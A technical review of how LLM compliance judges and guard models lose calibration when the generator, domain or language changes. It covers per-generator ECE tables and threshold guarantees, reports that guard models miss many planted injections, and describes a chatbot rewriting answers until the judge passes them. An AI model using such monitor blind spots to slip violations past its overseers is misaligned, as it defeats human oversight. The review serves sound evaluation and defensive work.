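# Reusing a Language-Model Judge's Calibration When the Generator, Domain or Language Changes

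## What calibration means for a compliance judge, and what can shift

A compliance judge is a language model that scores whether the output of another model, the generator, breaks a written rule. For example, a bank might forbid its customer-service chatbot to give personal investment advice, and use a judge to check the chatbot's answers because it can't pay people to read them all. Some judges are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. Others are guard models, which are language models trained further on examples of safe and unsafe text to classify safety. Operators use the scores to stop individual outputs and to estimate how often a generator breaks the rule.

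A judge's raw scores tend to be poor probabilities, so careful operators adjust them against human labels. Labels are expensive, and any batch covers only some generators, subjects and languages. Keeping the old adjustment when a new generator arrives avoids paying for more labels. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which looks at judges of answer correctness, this is justified only if the judge's calibration is effectively the same for every model under evaluation, and even moderate differences can materially distort the results.

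### A judge at work

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a fairly typical recent design, a safety classifier with 3 billion parameters. Its input has three parts: an instruction that sets the strictness, a yes/no question (does this content promote violence?) and the document to judge. The model does not write out an opinion. The software reads the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word, $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$, and rescales them so that the two add up to one:

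$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

This $s$ is the raw score, and anything above 0.5 counts as a violation. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) read scores the same way from nine guard models, some of which answer "safe" or "unsafe" instead.

A prompt in *AdaGuard* (2026) lists several policies and asks for a single word on each, "Compliance" or "Violation". An operator can also ask the judge to state a probability in its reply. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) did this with thirteen judges of answer correctness, and up to 21% of one judge's replies contained no usable number.

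A threshold turns the score into an action. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a validation set to choose a threshold that meets a target for errors or costs. With two thresholds, an operator can, for example, pass content that scores below 0.1, block content that scores above 0.8, and send the rest to a human. This kind of routing can work well. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities directly, as a detector of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and privacy violations. Median accuracy rose from 0.793 to 0.933 when the test kept only the half of Jev's decisions with probabilities furthest from 0.5.

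The bank also needs real probabilities to choose a threshold based on the harm each kind of error does. Suppose one missed violation does the bank as much harm as nine wrongly blocked answers. The bank should then block any answer with more than a one-in-ten chance of being a violation, which means setting the threshold at 0.1. This reasoning fails if a score of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a one-in-ten chance of a violation.

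### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A judge is calibrated if, for every score $p$ it gives, a fraction $p$ of the outputs with that score are violations. If $S$ is the score and $Y = 1$ means that the output is a violation, this condition is $P(Y = 1 \mid S = p) = p$.

Calibration is different from accuracy. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated classifier that returns 0.60. Anyone who treats that score as a "yes" will be wrong 40% of the time. A judge that gives every output 0.2 when 20% of outputs are violations is also perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish violations from other outputs. A judge can also classify well and be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving, Liu and colleagues measured an F1 of 92.8% for the guard model WildGuard,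 but a calibration error of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are right.

Ranking is a third property. A judge ranks well if violations tend to score higher than compliant outputs, and the usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation outscores a randomly chosen compliant output. Applying any strictly increasing function to all the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because every pair keeps its order and every tie stays a tie. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof. For example, if a violation scored 0.7 and a compliant output 0.6, squaring gives 0.49 and 0.36, which preserves their order. But squaring can ruin calibration. If 70% of the outputs that scored 0.7 were violations, their new score of 0.49 is too low.

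A high AUROC on a new generator's outputs is no evidence that the old probabilities still hold. Applying an increasing function to the scores also can't fix a judge that fails to distinguish violations from compliant outputs.

### Measuring miscalibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the outputs into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed share of violations, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

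$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{s}_k - \bar{y}_k\bigr|$$

Here $n_k$ of the $n$ outputs fall in bin $k$, with average score $\bar{s}_k$ and violation share $\bar{y}_k$. Published ECE figures need some care because there is a second version of the measure. Liu and colleagues bin by the judge's confidence in its own verdict and compare that with accuracy, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe". Errors can cancel in that version. Suppose half the outputs score 0.1 and a fifth of these are violations, while the other half score 0.9 and all of these are violations. The scores in both groups are off by 0.1, but average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.9, so the confidence version of ECE is zero.

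ECE is also unreliable on small samples. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier, drew 200 examples at a time and computed ECE over 15 bins. The true error was zero, but the measured error was systematically large. With 200 outputs spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin holds about 13. If the true violation rate in a bin is one half, the observed rate among 13 outputs is off by about 0.11 on average. ECE ignores the direction of these errors, so they don't cancel out. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) compares several ways of computing ECE, finds large errors for all of them on small samples, and advises against evaluating calibration on so little data. An ECE should at least be reported with the value that a perfectly calibrated judge would get on the same number of outputs.

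The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. It penalises uninformative scores as well as miscalibrated ones. The judge that always answers 0.2 has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.16, while a perfect judge would get 0. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab treat the Brier score as a primary measure and ECE as secondary. The model with the best Brier score is not always the most accurate. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), where models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their own confidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score.

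The Brier score depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are violations. An uninformative judge that always gives the base rate scores 0.16 when a fifth of outputs are violations and about 0.05 when a twentieth are. A judge may therefore get a better Brier score on a generator that produces fewer violations without being any better at detecting them.

### The calibration map

Guard models' confidences need adjustment. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models from 2023 and 2024 on judging whether a response was harmful. Each model's average ECE across four benchmarks of model responses was between 11.4% and 28.0%, and several models gave most of their judgments a confidence above 90%.

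The standard repair leaves the judge unchanged and converts its raw scores to calibrated probabilities with a function called a calibration map, which an operator fits on labelled outputs. If human labellers find that only 60% of the outputs with raw scores near 0.9 are violations, the map converts 0.9 to 0.6. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling, two common methods, normally produce increasing maps, so they don't change how the outputs are ranked.

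Some judges come with an error guarantee instead. They withhold a verdict when they are too uncertain, with the cut-off set on labelled data so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen level. *SCOPE* (2026), by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, applies this method to preferences between two answers, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), by the same three, applies it to factual correctness. The guarantee assumes that labelled and new outputs are exchangeable, roughly that they could have come from one well-shuffled pile. A new generator can break that assumption as easily as it can make a calibration map inaccurate.

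### Source, target and three kinds of shift

The source is the set of outputs on which an operator fitted the map, and the target is the set to which the operator now applies it. Suppose the bank fitted its map on answers from last year's generator and has since installed a new one. The literature on dataset shift distinguishes three changes that may have occurred.

Under **covariate shift**, the mix of outputs changes, but the chance that a given output is a violation stays the same. For example, a new generator might write longer answers and more answers about pensions, but a labeller would label any given answer just as before.

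A calibration map often fails after such a shift, because it uses only the score, and one score can cover different sorts of output. Suppose that, on the source data, half the answers with a raw score of 0.7 are short and half are long, and that 50% of the short ones and 90% of the long ones are violations. Overall, 70% are violations, so the score is correct. If the new generator writes only long answers, 90% of those scored 0.7 will be violations. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) illustrates the problem with a small neural network on synthetic data, where calibrating on source labels and calibrating on target labels can give different results.

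**Label shift** occurs when the base rate changes but violations and compliant outputs each look as they did before. The bank's new generator is an example if it gives investment advice less often than the old one but words it the same way. The judge's sensitivity (the share of real violations it flags) and specificity (the share of compliant outputs it passes) then carry over, as Moreo points out for classifiers in general. The probability of a violation at a given score changes with the base rate.

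**Conditional shift** means that the same output or score now carries a different chance of violation. The bank's lawyers might tighten the rule so that general remarks about index funds count as advice, and a sentence that was compliant in March becomes a violation in April. Or the new generator's violations might be harder to detect, with a disclaimer at the start and a fund recommendation three paragraphs later, so that low scores no longer indicate harmless text. This second case is covariate shift in terms of the text, because a careful human would still label each text as before, but it is conditional shift in terms of the score, which is the calibration map's only input. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls a change in what counts as a member of a class "concept shift", ranks it as the hardest type for any system that estimates base rates, and reports no known method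 designed to counter it.

A change in the kind of violation can be enough to break the label-shift assumption. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model for harmful content, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of a set of injections, which are instructions planted in the material that an AI agent reads. The rate of wrongful blocks was similar, at 9% and 10%. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and equals zero for an uninformative judge, was 0.76 on the curated violations and 0.44 on the injections. An operator who had measured this judge's error rates on the curated set would have greatly overestimated how well it could monitor agents.

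### The same judge at two base rates

Label shift is the mildest of the three in one respect, since the judge's error rates stay put. It is still enough to ruin a calibration. Take a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.9, and 1,000 outputs:

| Base rate | Violations flagged | Compliant outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Violations among passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
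| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 8% | 72 of 80 | 92 of 920 | 44% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% | 0.6% |

At a base rate of 20% a flag is right 69% of the time, and at 5% it is right 32% of the time. The judge is the same in both cases, but at 5% the generator produces fewer violations to catch and more compliant outputs to flag by mistake. By Bayes' rule, a flag from this judge multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 19 into 9 to 19.

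The middle row is included because *PreAct-Bench* (2026) estimates that roughly 8% of user queries in real deployments are malicious, though this is only a proxy for the share of outputs that break a rule. Base rates can be lower still. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models that check papers for fabricated citations. At a realistic base rate of 2%, flags from the best independent checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be right only about 16% of the time.

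A calibration map fitted at the 20% base rate would assign 0.69 to a flag from the judge in the table and 0.03 to a pass, and both numbers would be correct at that rate. On the 5% generator, the same map overstates the probability for every flag by 37 percentage points. The ECE would be only 0.07, because most outputs are passes and the error there is small, so a low average can hide a large error on the outputs that someone has to act on. Finely graded scores have the same problem. A calibrated 0.7 at a base rate of 20% should become 0.33 at 5%. A better judge would still need correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) notes that even the best possible classifier, calibrated on the source, needs a correction when the base rate changes.

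Jev shows the same dependence in real data. Guo and colleagues ran it on outputs from five small models across dozens of benchmarks. Its ECE was a good 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168, where a perfectly calibrated judge would have scored 0.074 at those sample sizes. Jev ranked outputs well throughout (median AUROC about 0.9), but its average probability typically missed a benchmark's base rate by 12 or 13 percentage points. Afrin and Shihab call calibration "local to a distribution", meaning that it belongs to a judge together with a particular distribution of outputs, and a new generator brings a new distribution.

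## What happens to calibration when the generator changes

Few studies report a judge's calibration separately for each generator. In the most direct one, from October 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of nine guard models on responses from ten generators. The generators, which include Llama2, Vicuna and Koala, are long out of date, and so are the exact figures. But the results still show how far a judge's calibration can move when only the generator changes.

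### Nine guard models and ten generators

The responses come from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Many are jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into complying. Liu and colleagues sorted 602 labelled responses by the model that wrote them and dropped the models with too few, which left 540 responses. The table shows each guard's lowest and highest ECE, the average of its ten values, and its ECE on the whole collection.

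| Guard model | Lowest ECE (%) | Highest ECE (%) | Average of ten (%) | All responses together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 10.5 (Llama2) | 49.4 (Solar) | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 5.8 (Qwen) | 39.4 (Zephyr) | 24.8 | 24.4 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 17.1 (Qwen) | 36.5 (Koala) | 27.8 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.2 (Solar) | 40.8 (Llama2) | 31.4 | 21.5 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 17.4 (Qwen) | 36.3 (Starling) | 27.6 | 12.1 |
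| HarmBench-Llama | 6.4 (Qwen) | 26.7 (Koala) | 20.1 | 27.1 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 3.0 (Qwen) | 30.1 (Solar) | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| MD-Judge | 14.4 (Qwen) | 26.2 (Koala) | 21.2 | 12.9 |
| WildGuard | 9.2 (Qwen) | 37.3 (Koala) | 19.8 | 13.1 |

Llama-Guard's confidence was off by about 10 points on Llama2's responses and by almost 50 on Solar's. The error depends on the pairing of judge and generator, so operators can't rely on a shared list of generators that are hard to judge. Qwen's responses give the lowest ECE for seven of the nine guards, but Llama-Guard's ECE is lowest on Llama2's responses and highest on Solar's, and the reverse is true for Aegis-Guard Defensive.

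The last column shows what an operator would see without splitting the results. Aegis-Guard Permissive has an ECE of 12.1% on the whole collection, yet no single generator gives it less than 17.4%. Errors in opposite directions cancel when the responses go into the same bins, as they did for Jev's pooled benchmarks. (HarmBench-Llama's pooled figure is far too high to fit its ten separate ones and is probably a misprint.)

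### How much of the spread is noise

The ten sets are small, with 69 responses from Llama2, 68 from Vicuna, 65 from Orca2, 64 from Baichuan2, 62 from Qwen, 59 from Koala, 45 from Solar, 38 from OpenChat, 37 from Starling and 33 from Zephyr. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins, so many of the bins can only have held a few responses.

Small samples affect these numbers in two ways. First, they bias ECE upward. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated judge whose confidences are spread evenly between 50% and 100% would have an ECE of about 15% on 33 responses and 11% on 69, just by chance. If its confidences were all near 95%, the figures would be only 3% and 2%. Most of the guards are closer to the second case, since they tend to give very high confidences.

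The bias also shrinks as the true error grows. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) simulated models with good, mediocre and bad calibration, and found that sample size distorts the estimate most for the well-calibrated ones. Roelofs and colleagues found the same. To reduce the bias, they recommend bins that hold equal numbers of outputs, whereas Liu and colleagues used bins of equal width. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes measuring the error on held-out data instead. Because the bias is smaller when the true error is large, chance has probably raised the low figures in the table more than the high ones, and Solar's 49.4% can't be a small-sample artefact.

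The other effect is random scatter, which makes the gaps look bigger rather than smaller. A set has 54 responses on average. At that size and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is about 5 points for the measured accuracy and roughly the same for the ECE. Among ten such measurements of the same true value, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 17 points. Chance alone could therefore explain MD-Judge's gap of 12 points, and it may explain most of the gaps of 19 or 20 points for four other guards. The gaps for Llama-Guard (39 points), Llama-Guard 2 (34), WildGuard (28) and HarmBench-Mistral (27) are too large to be mostly chance.

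### Does varied training data help?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency comes from training guards on a single model's responses. NVIDIA trained the Aegis guards on responses from Mistral, and Meta trained the Llama-Guard series on responses from its internal Llama models. The responses used to train WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers came from a wider range of models.

The averages fit this explanation. The three guards with varied training data have average ECEs between 18.6% and 20.1%, while the five trained on a single source average between 24.8% and 31.7%. (The HarmBench classifiers had an advantage here, because the test responses were originally the validation set used to develop them.) But the explanation doesn't account for the spread across generators. WildGuard's ECE still runs from 9.2% on Qwen to 37.3% on Koala, a wider range than either Aegis guard shows.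 Familiarity with a generator's family doesn't reliably help either. Llama-Guard does best on Llama2, but Llama-Guard 3 has an ECE of 27.4% there, about the same as its average. Varied training data seems to reduce the typical error, but the error still differs between generators.

A low ECE on a generator that resists attacks is also limited evidence that a guard is well calibrated. Liu and colleagues ran the same attacks on three commercial models, and all nine guards had an ECE of exactly zero on GPT-4's responses. The attacks had failed, so the guards had only clear refusals to classify. On GPT-3.5's responses, Llama-Guard's ECE was 39.1%.

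### Newer guards and generators

The most recent per-generator figures come from *ProbGuard* (August 2026), in which Huang, Yao and colleagues tested six existing guard models on Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B. The task differs from ordinary judging because the guards saw only the first ten tokens of each response and had to predict whether the full response would be unsafe. To estimate the true probability, the researchers had the generator finish each response 16 times and labeled the results with their own model. Any bias in that model's labels would carry over into the ECE.

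The samples are much larger this time, with three sets of 1,000 prompts. For one set, ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, had an ECE of 28.7% on Qwen3's responses and 6.1% on Gemma2's. Across all 18 combinations of guard and prompt set, the median gap in ECE between the best and worst generator was about 10 points, and the largest was 28. Chance can't explain gaps of that size in samples this large. The largest gaps from 2024 were bigger, but extreme gaps are less likely with only three generators.

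Judges that classify better still have calibration problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest classifiers in its comparison, but their confidences are less reliable than the leading model's. However, it doesn't separate the results by generator.

### A guarantee that held for new generators

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. Its judges predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Mistral-7B judges first and gives a verdict only if its confidence is above a cut-off. Otherwise the comparison goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If none is confident enough, there is no verdict.

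The procedure sets each judge's cut-off using 500 human-labelled comparisons. It starts with a very strict cut-off and lowers it step by step. At each step it computes an upper confidence bound on how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people, and it stops before the bound passes the permitted level. If the labelled and new comparisons come from the same distribution, agreement with people will reach the chosen target with at least 90% probability.

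To see what happens when that assumption fails, Jung and colleagues split Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so that no judged model appeared on both sides. They set the cut-offs on one side, applied them to the other, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits.

| Target agreement | Average agreement | Comparisons with a verdict | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
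| 70% | 73.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The guarantee held at every level, but the judges decided somewhat fewer comparisons. At the 85% target, they decided 55.4%, compared with 63.2% when the same models could appear on both sides.

This doesn't mean the judges' confidences were good probabilities. Jung and colleagues also tried taking GPT-4's confidence at face value, accepting every verdict with a confidence above 85%. Even when the generators didn't change, that rule met the 85% target in only 0.1% of runs.

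### Why both results can hold

A cut-off requires much less of a judge than a calibration map does, because the verdicts above it only have to be right often enough as a group. Suppose 88% of the accepted verdicts agree with people on the old generators and 86% on the new ones. The 85% guarantee still holds, even if a stated confidence of 0.95 corresponds to an agreement rate of 0.80 on one model and 0.92 on another. ECE includes all of those discrepancies, as well as the doubtful cases that Jung's judges were allowed to skip.

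Preference judging also avoids one of the main problems, a shift in the base rate, if the order of the two answers is random. The first answer is then better about half the time, whichever models wrote the two. In compliance judging, the base rate can change with the generator.

The splits were also an easier test than a real replacement. Each side of a split contains many Chatbot Arena models, so the peculiarities of any one model have little effect, and an average agreement of 85% could include 95% on some models and 75% on others. A random split is also as likely to go from strong models to weak ones as the reverse, whereas operators usually replace a generator with a stronger one.

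The 2024 experiment is limited too, because its main figures describe raw scores, and an operator who reuses a calibration wants to know whether adjusted scores carry over. An extra experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that a simple adjustment leaves the differences in place. With a single temperature fitted on other data, Llama-Guard's ECE was still 8.9% on Llama2 and 46.9% on Solar.

The per-generator results are closer to the bank's situation, because the bank is replacing one chatbot with another and wants a probability for each answer. The Chatbot Arena result matters more to someone who judges a broad mix of models and can leave doubtful cases to people.

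### Judging stronger generators

New generators are usually better than old ones, so the direction of the change matters. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) tested the effect of direction directly. The study measured accuracy rather than calibration, and its judges decided which of two answers was correct, not whether an output broke a rule.

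They sorted nine generators into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger group, and both groups answered the same questions. On olympiad mathematics problems, the weaker models solved 17% to 26% and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same generator, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style. A judge got credit only if it picked the right answer in both presentation orders. Random guessing would earn credit 25% of the time.

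Singh and colleagues then trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on answers from one group and tested them on both. They used three methods: imitation of good judgments, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and a combination of the two. DPO teaches a model to favour good judgments over bad ones. The table gives the mathematics results for the largest judge, Mistral-24B, with the combined method. Of the nine combinations of judge and method, this one lost the most on newer answers.

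| Mistral-24B as a judge | Accuracy on older generators | Accuracy on newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older generators | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on newer generators | 68.5% | 71.1% |

All nine combinations that learned from older generators did worse on answers from newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The three untrained judges also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so part of the drop has another cause, apparently that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But outdated training also contributes, since eight of the nine combinations that learned from newer generators did better on newer answers than on older ones.

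Retraining the judges on newer answers raised their accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained by imitation alone gained the least. The retrained judges remained usable on the older generators, with accuracy between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of the judges they replaced.

Giving an existing judge some extra training on new answers takes less compute than retraining it from scratch. In Singh and colleagues' results, this improved accuracy on new questions only modestly, though they describe it as a balanced compromise. With DPO, the extra training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on newer generators from 33.9% to 37.2%, while retraining from scratch reached 40.9%. The other two judges gained less than a percentage point from the extra training.

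The size of the loss also depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, outdated judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points, about as much as judges with no training did.

Suppose an operator had calibrated the Mistral judge on older answers, so that its average confidence matched its accuracy of 71.4%. If its confidences stayed the same on newer answers while its accuracy fell to 65.2%, the judge would be overconfident by about 6 points, and its ECE would be at least that high. Most of the other judges would be overconfident by 1 to 5 points. These gaps are small compared with the differences between generators in the guard-model studies, perhaps because every pair here contains exactly one right answer, so the base rate can't change. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a compliance judge and measured its calibration.

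### How a generator moves a judge's scores

Several mechanisms are plausible, and the evidence for them is uneven. The best-supported one for guard models is that they partly judge the request instead of the response. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-Guard on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, each followed by a blank response. Although a blank response can't be harmful, the average probability they assigned to "safe" was 62% to 63% after harmless requests and only 16% to 29% after harmful ones.

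A judge like this gives similar scores to a generator that complies with harmful requests and one that refuses them. Suppose 100 answers to harmful requests from each generator score 0.8. If the old generator complied in 70 of its answers, the calibration map will convert 0.8 to 0.7. If the new generator complies in 30, the map should convert 0.8 to 0.3. The compliance rate at a given score has changed, so this is conditional shift with respect to the score, even though the requests and the rule are the same.

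**Style and length.** Generators phrase the same content differently, and phrasing affects judges' scores. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reworded responses while preserving their meaning and found that guard models' safety scores changed, especially for smaller models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A new chatbot that apologises more could therefore get different scores for the same advice.

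Evidence on length is weaker. Singh and colleagues list length bias among the known faults of prompted judges, but Jung and colleagues found no sign that differences in length affected when their judges withheld a verdict. Length can also matter if responses are truncated before judging. Liu and colleagues cut responses off at 500 tokens, and any operator who does the same will miss violations that come later, so more of a wordier generator's violations will receive low scores.

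Earlier studies that Singh and colleagues cite found that language models can recognise text they have written and tend to prefer it. For this reason, Singh and colleagues excluded each judge's own model from the generators that supplied its training data. A compliance judge might similarly give low violation scores to a generator from its own family.

The results from Huang and colleagues allow a rough check, because three of the guards come from the same model families as the generators. Llama-Guard 3 had its lowest ECE on Llama3 for all three prompt sets, and ShieldGemma had its lowest on Gemma2. But Qwen3Guard had its highest on Qwen3. Guards from other families also had consistently lower ECE on some generators than on others. PolyGuard, for example, always had its lowest on Llama3 and its highest on Gemma2. Differences in base rates could produce all of these patterns. If a generator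 rarely produces unsafe responses, a guard that rarely flags anything will appear well calibrated on it, and a guard that flags almost everything will appear very poorly calibrated. ECE also ignores the direction of errors, so it can't be used to tell whether a guard was too lenient on the generator from its own family.

**Shared errors.** A judge may also miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. If both the bank's chatbot and its judge have learned that recommending an index fund isn't investment advice, the judge will confidently pass the violation, even without favouritism. The evidence is indirect. Singh and colleagues cite work showing that models often struggle to tell their own correct answers from their incorrect ones, but whether the same happens with written rules remains open. If it does, a judge's low scores will be least trustworthy on the generators that most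 resemble the judge.

A more capable generator may break rules in ways that are harder to see. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. This comparison is between kinds of content rather than generators, but it suggests that if a new chatbot stopped making crude mistakes and kept making subtle ones, the base rate of violations would fall while a larger share of those remaining would get low scores. The drop in accuracy that Singh and colleagues found even in untrained judges is consistent with this, though they found it only for mathematics and exam questions.

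**Selection by the judge.** The judge's errors become more common when someone uses its scores to choose the outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected more than 6,000 human labels on the outputs of four models under attack. One of the attacks generates up to 10,000 responses to slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the one that a judge rates as most harmful. Many of its apparent successes were harmless responses that the judge had wrongly rated as harmful.

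The bank could cause the opposite problem by letting its new chatbot rewrite each answer until the judge passes it. Every answer that reaches a customer would then have a low score, and the violations among them would be the ones the judge misses. A map fitted on unfiltered answers would underestimate the number of violations.

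## What happens when the domain or the language changes

A calibration can stop being accurate even when the generator stays the same. The bank might fit its calibration map on questions about savings accounts and then let the chatbot answer questions about mortgages, or fit it in English and then launch in Spanish. A new domain usually changes the requests, the base rate and the difficulty of the judge's task, so several kinds of shift tend to occur together.

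### Thirteen judges in eight domains

The broadest test of a domain change is Afrin and Shihab's September 2026 audit. Its judges scored whether answers were correct, not whether they broke a rule. Its domains are eight English tasks, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, dialogue summaries and writing code, with 40 questions each. A small generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered every question. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the generator's answer, and wrote a number between 0 and 1 for how correct the generator's answer was. Most labels came from fixed rules, such as comparing the last number in an answer with the right one or running the code against tests.

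The audit calls moving a calibration from one domain to another a transfer. Its eight domains give 56 transfers per judge, so the eight open judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters account for 448, four newer ones with 7 to 9 billion for 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 56. The eight small judges also scored answers from a second generator, Llama-3.2-1B, which adds 448 transfers and brings the total to 1,176.

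For the small judges and the first generator, the raw Brier score ranged from 0.125 to 0.875 across the transfers and averaged 0.414. That average is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. The newer open judges averaged 0.299, which is also worse than 0.25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.232, which is only slightly better.

Afrin and Shihab measured the Brier score on 24 questions per domain, and the two extreme scores, 0.125 and 0.875, are exactly 3/24 and 21/24. A judge that answers only 0 or 1 gets those scores when it is wrong 3 times or 21 times. If a judge rates everything as 1, its Brier score is the share of wrong answers, so it varies with the generator's success rate in each domain. Some of the spread is therefore probably a base-rate effect. It can't all be, because a correction that assumes pure label shift made the probabilities slightly worse on average.

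Ranking changed less, with AUROC moving by 0.117 on average between the source and target domains. Afrin and Shihab conclude that calibration drifts independently of ranking. But the average AUROC was only 0.611, where 0.5 is guessing, so the ranking was weak to begin with. By a rough calculation, chance alone would move AUROC by about 0.1 between samples this small. The result is compatible with no real change in ranking, but it isn't evidence that a good ranking survives a change of domain.

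The Brier scores are also imprecise. With 24 questions, the standard error for one judge in one domain can reach 0.1, so the result of a single transfer is weak evidence. The 448 transfers are also not independent, because they reuse the same 64 combinations of judge and domain. The overall spread is still far too wide to be due to chance, but it includes differences between judges as well as between domains.

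Two details of the design may have made the domains look more different than they are. The prompt cut each answer off after 300 characters. Worked solutions in mathematics are often longer, so a judge may never have seen the final number that determined the label. For 65% of the summaries, overlap with the reference was inconclusive, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters labeled them correct or incorrect.

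In 34% of the small judges' transfers between domains, a Platt map fitted on the first domain gave a worse Brier score on the second than the raw scores did. The difference in accuracy between the two domains was a poor predictor of when this would happen.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Badshah and colleagues ran a cleaner test, with larger samples, on judges that choose the better of two answers. Their method, SCOPE, shows the judge the two answers in both orders, averages the two probabilities, and accepts the verdict only if the average is far enough from 0.5. To set the cut-off for a 10% error target, SCOPE scores the accepted verdicts on labelled comparisons, adding 0.1 points for each correct verdict and subtracting 0.9 for each wrong one. It then picks the loosest cut-off with a total score of at least one point.

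The cut-off was set on one benchmark and used on another, with 2,000 comparisons from each and 500 random splits. The four judges agreed with the labels on 81% to 89% of RewardBench comparisons, but on only 74% to 81% of those from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. The table gives the error rate among accepted verdicts, against a target of 10%.

| Judge | RewardBench to MT-Bench | RewardBench to Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench to RewardBench | Chatbot Arena to RewardBench |
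|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 14.9% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18.3% | 18.7% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.3% | 20.3% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.9% | 17.1% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Cut-offs from the easier benchmark let through up to twice the permitted errors on the harder ones. Cut-offs from the harder benchmarks gave error rates of only 3.5% to 6.7% on the easier one. Between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are about equally hard, error rates stayed roughly within the limit, although Qwen2.5-7B reached 12.2% when its cut-off came from Chatbot Arena.

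Qwen2.5-32B, for example, is right on 89.4% of RewardBench, so SCOPE can set a cut-off there that accepts almost every verdict and still keeps errors under 10%. On MT-Bench, where the judge is right only 78.4% of the time, the same cut-off accepts 98.0% of verdicts, including most of the wrong ones. A cut-off set on MT-Bench itself would have accepted about half.

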